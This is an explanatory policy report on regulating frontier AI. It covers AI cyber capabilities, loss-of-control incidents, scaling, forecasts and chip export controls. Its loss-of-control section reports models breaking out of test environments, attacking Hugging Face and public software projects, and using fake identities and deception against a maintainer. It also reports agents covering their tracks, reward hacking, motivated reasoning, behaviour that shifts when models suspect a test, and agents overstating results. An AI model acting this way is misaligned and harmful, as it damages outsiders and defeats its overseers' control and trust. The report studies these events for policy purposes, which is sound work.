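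Maintainers have been less impressed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, analysed Anthropic's public list in September. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The list contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, received five reports, one of which was a real vulnerability. Garrity also found that Anthropic reported 421 fixes on its dashboard but only 202 on its list.

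Anthropic therefore seems to have overstated how serious many of the flaws were, and its record-keeping was poor. Garrity still considers AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding vulnerabilities. Even if only half of the supposedly serious flaws are serious, that leaves thousands of them in software that much of the internet relies on.

### Attacks on real victims

Attackers were using AI well before Mythos. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. That November it disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the operation, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

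The spies targeted about 30 organisations and got into only a few. Claude also made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Both accounts come from the company whose model the attackers used, but they show that an attacker can hand most of the work to a model. The attackers used 2025 models, which were far weaker than those of late 2026.

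Cyberattacks have not yet increased in step with AI's ability to carry them out, although several developers' models got into real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had still not seen such a rise in November, but its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "an unprecedented rise" within months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

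The delay has several possible reasons. The developers of the strongest models restrict who can use them for hacking. Victims of espionage may not notice for months or years. Attackers may also have little need for newly discovered flaws, because old ones still work. The NCSC says even hackers linked to states often get in through flaws for which a fix has been available for some time. This last reason is only partly comforting, because it means many organisations are easy targets for a cheap automated attacker.

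### Which side gains more

A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. The NCSC thinks the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. They can also search their code for flaws before they release it. A single fix to a popular program protects everyone who installs the fix, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim's systems separately.

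Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, gave a more pessimistic view two months earlier. He argued that an attacker's AI gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or fails. A defender's AI usually can't tell whether it has succeeded, and a mistake can shut down the business it is protecting. Defenders therefore need a person to approve its actions, which slows them down. Chismon was describing the present, so his view is compatible with the annual review, which describes an advantage that defenders could have if they invest.

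AISI found that Mythos kept doing better as testers let it compute for longer, which costs more. The technologist Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, concluded that to secure a system, defenders must spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Apple and Google can outspend attackers on products with billions of users. A hospital running old, specialised software or a volunteer maintaining an open-source project probably can't.

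Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone fixes it, and fixing is now the slower step. On May 22, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 flaws that the company had reported to open-source projects, of which 97 were patched (Openwall, 2026). On November 2, it listed 5,087 reported flaws, of which 629 were patched (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled to about 4,460. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they can't keep up.

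By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days to give the developer time to fix it. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding the same flaw. They have about a 60% chance of finding it during the 90 days, but only a 13% chance if the developer fixes it in two weeks. If better AI raises their daily chance to 5%, even a two-week wait gives them about a 51% chance. Better attack tools can therefore leave everyone worse off for a while, even if defenders have them too, unless fixes also speed up.

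Users then have to install the fix. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread to about 150 countries two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations after the Zero Energy result to connect fewer systems to the internet and apply patches within hours. Most organisations take much longer than that to apply patches.

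Some evidence suggests that AI can also speed up fixing flaws. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast mostly because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for anyone else. The British government tried AI on its own networks and found hundreds of potential problems, including critical ones.

### How long the head start lasts

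Restricting a model like Mythos gives defenders time only until attackers can get an equally capable model. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

The most important deadline is the release of an equally capable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, and the models were cheap to use. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far.

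Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was further behind than that gap might suggest. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. It took full control in none of the 41 cases, while the American models did so in 20. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

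If the 4-to-7-month gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the recent jumps so quickly, and Kimi K3's results are a reason to expect a longer wait. A few extra months would help, but they wouldn't be enough to clear the backlog at the current rate of patching.

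Open weights also remove more of the protection against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. Unlike a would-be bioterrorist, a hacker needs only a computer and a target, so little besides the target's own defences can prevent an attack. But open models would also help defenders who can't get or afford approved access to closed ones.

### Cyberattacks compared with a nuclear attack

No cyberattack has killed nearly as many people as a nuclear attack. Cost estimates for past incidents are rough, but they indicate the scale of the damage.

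| Event | Cost | Deaths | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | Small | None known | Operators restored power to about 225,000 customers within roughly six hours |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Up to $4 billion | None confirmed, though English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments | Days to weeks for most victims |
| NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide, 2017 | About $10 billion | None confirmed | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days |
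| Attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About £1.9 billion | None | Factories stopped for about five weeks |
| Atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Much of two cities | 110,000 to 210,000 | Decades of illness among survivors |

The financial cost of cybercrime can be comparable to that of a nuclear explosion. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world about $500 billion a year, but acknowledges that the figure is hard to estimate. That would be like having the damage of a NotPetya attack every week. However, this is less than half a percent of the world's yearly output and is spread over millions of victims, whereas a nuclear explosion can destroy a city.

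Some cyberattacks kill people, mainly by disrupting hospitals. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on US hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over about five years. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for elderly or disabled people.

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure could do much more harm. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Most such attacks would be closer to the Jaguar Land Rover case than to a catastrophe, but a long blackout would be more serious. When a winter storm cut power to millions of Texan homes for days in 2021, officials counted 246 deaths from the storm. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and Cambridge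 researchers imagined a cyberattack that left 93 million Americans without electricity. They put the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version.

AI could make such an attack more likely by making it cheap to attack many targets at once. A thousand attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total $168,000, less than the salaries of a small team of hackers. Nobody knows how many would succeed against real utilities. If several power companies, hospitals and water suppliers failed together in midwinter, thousands of people might die. To kill hundreds of thousands, a cyberattack would probably have to start a war or keep a large country's electricity off for months.

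Most of the damage from cyberattacks is also reversible. Engineers can restore data from backups and restart power stations, although destroyed transformers can take a year or more to replace, and nobody can make stolen secrets secret again. Deaths are irreversible whether a cyberattack or a nuclear bomb causes them, but a blackout gives people time to find heat, water and generators, whereas a nuclear bomb kills most of its victims before anyone can respond.

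### Weapon or security problem

The case for calling frontier models weapons depends on what they can do when their safeguards are off. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened test network from a general instruction, work that armies and spy agencies employ specialists to do. Governments already treat some hacking tools somewhat like arms. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added tools for making and running intrusion software to its list. In June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking intelligence agencies warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months.

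Horne considers the problem serious but manageable for organisations. He says the risk is growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because organisations have tolerated old weaknesses for decades and can no longer get away with it. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their goals. The remedies are familiar, such as replacing obsolete systems and installing updates. Zero Energy weakens one part of this view, because the models there did original research as well as applying known methods. The title of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) shows that the agency took the result seriously.

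A model without safeguards can fairly be called a weapon when an intruder uses it, but unlike a nuclear warhead, the same model can also help defenders fix the flaws it finds. A ban on possessing such models would take them away from Mozilla and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The cyber evidence better supports controlling who can use a model without safeguards, and delaying the release of weights until defenders have had time to use the same abilities.

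How long that delay should be depends on how these models perform against defenders who respond to the attack, which nobody has measured well. If GPT-6.2 Astra can also beat an alert security team, patching alone won't be enough, and the case for much stricter control of its successors becomes considerably stronger. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, and the next version of Zero Energy will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

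## Evidence on loss of control, and what further training may bring

AI models can help bioterrorists and hackers do harm, but they can also attack people when nobody has asked them to. In July 2026, models broke into real companies' computers and tried to deceive real people during tests that researchers had started only to measure the models' hacking skills.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent danger. They can go off by accident, and one nearly did in 1961 after an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. But engineers can make a bomb safer with switches, which it cannot try to get around. In 2026, AI models repeatedly acted against their operators' intentions. The operators could still stop them, but only after noticing what was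 happening, which in one case took more than a week.

### How training produces behaviour nobody intended

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, however the model earned the score. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and scores each one with tests. The model can write a good program, or it can find a trick that passes the tests without solving the task. If honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time and tricks pass 80%, a trick is four times as likely to earn a reward, and training will push the model towards tricks. Researchers call this reward hacking. About a decade ago, for example, a program trained to play a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

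More capable models find more elaborate ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, copied the original software into its answer and got a high reward. During one training run, OpenAI's models increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behavior.

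A model can also learn a goal that matches the developers' goal only in the situations it trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Running right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so nothing in training taught the agent which one mattered. A language model that has practised on thousands of solvable tasks might similarly learn never to give up, and then keep going when the only remaining solution is forbidden.

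Models also learn what tests look like, which makes the first two problems hard to measure. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. If it concludes instead that its surroundings are simulated, it may behave worse than usual, because nobody can get hurt in a simulation. The investigations of 2026 found both kinds of suspicion.

None of these problems requires a model to be conscious or to dislike people.

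### The British test that reached a real software project

Between July 25 and July 28, 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately left the agents connected to the internet, so no model had to escape to reach it.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.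 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the first security alert. But several cases came close to causing harm, and an attentive person, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

AISI's setup contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. This isn't a full explanation, because Mythos 5 did the same in runs with correct instructions.

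Mythos 5 may have attacked because it mistook real people for characters in the exercise, as it said in its written reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary of the work so far, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every replay, including those with all 16 additions.

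An explicit section telling Mythos 5 not to attack worked much better, but the model ignored even that in 3 of 25 replays. It also gave poor reasons for its conclusions. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing the attack, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

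Mythos 5 could work out the right answer when asked but failed to act on it while pursuing a task, so ignorance is not a good explanation. For a regulator this is worse than ignorance, because the model would have scored well on an ethics questionnaire.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, did so in 1% and 0.3%, and the still newer Opus 5.5 never did.

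Some of this rapid drop may be real improvement, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain for the opposite reason, since in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

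### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats them as separate from the British incident. In these tests, each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside contractor's mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Effect on outsiders |
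|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for software in the Python language | Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, in four runs | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped on realising that they were real | Unauthorised access |
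| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Unauthorised access |

These incidents did more harm than AISI's, but far less than an ordinary criminal hack can do. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the internal model usually kept attacking, so the fact that it stopped on its own in the original run is less reassuring than it looks.

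In July, Anthropic explained the incidents as operational failures in which Claude mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. It now says Claude's statements did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its later analysis found the same bias that AISI did. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious as these four, which suggests that such behaviour is rare across Anthropic's testing and training.

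Pre-release tests had given no warning. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but Opus 4.8 attacked outsiders far less often in AISI's scenarios. Rates also vary enormously with the scenario, so nobody can currently give a single trustworthy figure for how often a model will misbehave. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, many times more often than in AISI's 100 challenges.

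### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face breach

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The site did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that models in one of its own hacking tests had carried out the breach, so the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's runaway test are one event. AISI's incident happened about two weeks later and involved different agents.

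OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, the test of 898 software flaws that researchers had also used to measure Mythos. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. They got onto the internet anyway, found a way to leave each other messages, and began to divide up the work, with some calling themselves a "swarm".

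From July 10 the agents attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on other services. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19. According to OpenAI, the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

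The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Many of them had found the answer they needed days before, but they had read online that the test also checked how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Some agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to join. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when one of the others posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

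OpenAI had in effect lost control of these agents for at least 11 days, because it did not know what they were doing. It regained control after the alarm. Earlier, in late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant.

Ordinary precautions would have helped a lot. OpenAI ran the test without the protections on its public products. It later found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

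OpenAI then paused some of its training twice. It announced the first pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Astra had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

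The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, followed a separate escape in which an internal research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). Since then, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains, frontier training has run without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

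OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily stopping expensive work. Less encouragingly, a model escaped again two months after the July incident, when the company was already spending heavily on containment.

Almost all of these cases happened during hacking tests with safeguards off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, while UK AISI wrote in its incident report that it could not yet tell how likely it was outside tests. At least one case happened outside testing, and Anthropic (2026) cites it as a warning sign. A volunteer who maintained the charting library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. The attack harmed one person's reputation and involved no hacking.

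### Cheating that spreads between agents

The messages between OpenAI's agents raise the possibility that a group of agents behaves worse than its members would alone. Sumer Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, which reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

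Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent cheating, and agents that had begun to cheat also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These were experiments, so nobody outside them was harmed, and cheating on a task is much less serious than breaking into a company. The refusals in the Hugging Face case show that bad examples don't sway every agent. Still, the results are a problem for any rule that relies on testing models one at a time, because a model could pass such a test and then cheat when its owner deploys a thousand copies that can see each other's work.

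### How fast the models are improving

None of the models described so far could have resisted a determined effort to switch it off. The larger worry is about their successors, so it matters how quickly the technique is producing better models.

One measure is pretraining loss, a model's average error when predicting the next piece of text. If the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 55% instead of 50%. Lower loss has generally gone along with better performance on a wide range of tasks.

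Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls predictably as developers use more computing:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Here *C* is training compute. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, so reducing the loss through compute alone quickly becomes expensive.

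In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the loss of its successive base models on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This points to better methods as well as bigger training runs.

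The figures come from one company and one kind of text. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and now works at Anthropic, argued in December that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It also doesn't show whether a model will stay within its instructions. But the data make it hard to argue that pretraining has stopped producing gains.

### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, they can help build better systems, which can do more of the research. People who expect superintelligence soon mostly base that expectation on this feedback loop, which they call an intelligence explosion.

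AI systems already do part of the work of developing new AI systems. Anthropic told investors in October that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code in September. Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it deserves some scepticism.

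Even taken at face value, a 26% share of the work would speed up research only modestly. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, when Claude was doing most of the work, which makes it easy to underestimate beforehand. The speed-up would also depend on having enough chips for the experiments.

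Tests of research skill have given mixed results. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. It used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models a harder problem. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering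 for two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Models can now choose and run experiments very well, but they are much worse at coming up with new ideas worth testing. That limits the feedback loop for now. Counting on this limit to last would be unwise, because people said much the same about mathematics at the end of 2025.

### The argument that the technique is the hazard

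Some people conclude that regulators who examine individual models are looking in the wrong place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the starkest version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers will keep scaling up current methods until they produce superintelligence.
2. These methods select for behaviour that scores well. They don't let anyone choose or inspect a system's goals, so a superintelligence would probably end up with goals that differ from what its makers wanted.
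3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so such a system would have reason to acquire power and avoid being switched off.
4. It would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it would succeed.
5. Nothing in its goals would require keeping people alive.

If this is right, the fact that a model is harmless now is little evidence that the method used to train it is safe. A regulator would have to stop the training before it produced superintelligence, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Some supporters of the argument therefore want a treaty against superintelligence and have little interest in rules for chatbots.

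The events of 2026 support the second step fairly well. Two leading developers trained models that did things the developers strongly disapproved of, and Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning without finding a single root cause. There is also a hint of the third step, because some of OpenAI's agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

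But wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting to rule the world. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. Mythos 5 did try to cover its tracks in AISI's test, but it did so to finish the exercise. A supporter of the argument can reply that the goal didn't need to be grand, since an agent that only wanted an exam answer still took over other people's computers to get it. This reply supports the third step of the argument well, but it doesn't support the fourth, which concerns a kind of system that nobody has observed.

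AI researchers take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously, but most don't expect it. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The answers date from late 2023, and people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting, so the survey is mainly evidence that more than a fringe of researchers are worried.

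### The case for ordinary control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to do so, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do only what its access allows, and that people can limit that access, monitor the system and build in fail-safes, as they do with other machinery.

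Skeptics doubt that anyone would hand great power to an unreliable system. They argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would first fail at smaller tasks, and its owners would stop trusting it. If they are right, engineers could solve misalignment as they go along, and nuclear-style controls would be an overreaction.

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents provide some good evidence for the kinds of fixes that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In the Hugging Face case, the agents got out through flaws in ordinary software that OpenAI has since patched or isolated, and protections that already existed would have prevented much of the damage. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents.

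But the same case exposes a weakness in their argument. Slow adoption protects the public from a new system only if the system stays in the laboratory until someone adopts it. OpenAI's agents attacked another company from inside a laboratory, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Adoption isn't always slow either. If Anthropic's estimate is even roughly right, the share of its research that it trusted Claude to lead rose from almost none to a quarter in six months.

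A bad system does not always fail at small tasks first. Mythos 5 passed its pre-release tests well enough for Anthropic to use it, and the developers learned of its worst behaviour only after it had affected real people. A more capable model might do more damage before anyone noticed.

### When superintelligence might come

Forecasts differ by decades. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happened this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Beating those professionals is a lower bar than superintelligence. Both groups answered before most of that year's results in mathematics, which have since led some people to change their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who used to think superintelligence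 was at least most of a decade away, said in November that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030.

The researcher Ege Erdil, one of the better-informed sceptics, has previously argued that research depends on scarce computing for experiments as well as on thinking, so a vast supply of artificial researchers would soon run short of chips. In a debate with Patel's other guests on November 27, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

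But Erdil, a sceptic, also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Such an explosion would be very hard to regulate once it had started. People might well keep control of the resulting systems, but if they failed catastrophically one time in 20, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be 1%. Nobody has a good way to measure that failure rate, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being given the tests that might help.

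## Whether strict rules could control chips, training runs, weights and research

Nuclear control relies on scarce, detectable material. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips that a frontier model requires, so most serious proposals for strict control start with chips. Governments could also try to control training runs, the weights they produce, and the research behind them.

### Chips and data centres

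Developers train frontier models on processors such as Nvidia's H100, which costs over $30,000 and often serves as the unit for counting computing capacity. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to check because advanced AI requires it.

A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

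A registration scheme would track each chip from the factory. The maker would record its serial number, buyers would need permission to resell it, and data centres would have to declare their chips and let inspectors count them. This is easier in one respect than accounting for plutonium, because inspectors can count chips exactly, whereas they have to measure plutonium and allow for error.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speeds they assume, 10,000 H100s would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), a scale that no known model passed until 2025, and 1,000 would need more than three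 years. So a country would struggle today to hide a training run of that size.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of checking where chips are. Governments could start physical inspections immediately, but inspectors would need access to every site. Later, governments could use the chips themselves to verify location. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device near the server.

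Frontier data centres are also becoming harder to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest one in June 2030 will need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. But companies may respond to a shortage of power by splitting a training run across several sites, each of which would be easier to hide.

Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (inference). With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables. They could also measure a site's power use or rerun some of the work that its operator declared. Reinforcement learning makes these checks harder because a model being trained this way spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference.

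### The US conditions on chip sales

The United States already attaches conditions to some chip sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It had previously presumed that it would refuse to license sales of these chips to China. It now considers applications case by case for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and for equivalent or weaker chips. An exporter has to show that:

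- the chip is on sale in the United States, and supply there is sufficient
- making chips for China won't take factory capacity away from American customers
- shipments to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of shipments to American customers
- the buyer has adequate security and screens its own customers, so that unauthorised people can't use the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance.

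Global Sanctions' *US amends China semiconductor export licensing procedure* (2026) describes the supply conditions, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026) describes the rule on remote access. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Customers must also promise not to disclose the weights of models they train on the chips without informing the US government, according to Scott Alexander's post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

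Alexander says these rules go a substantial part of the way to full chip control, which seems too generous. The new policy permits sales that BIS used to refuse, and it doesn't apply to American buyers. The first three conditions protect American supply, not safety. Laboratory tests can show that a chip is no more powerful than its seller claims, but they can't show what someone does with it in China. BIS is still stricter about shipments of these chips to China from other countries, which it presumes it will refuse to permit, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

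The conditions show that chipmakers can obey detailed rules about their customers, but these rules are much more like a bank's identity checks than nuclear inspection.

### Training runs and how thresholds decay

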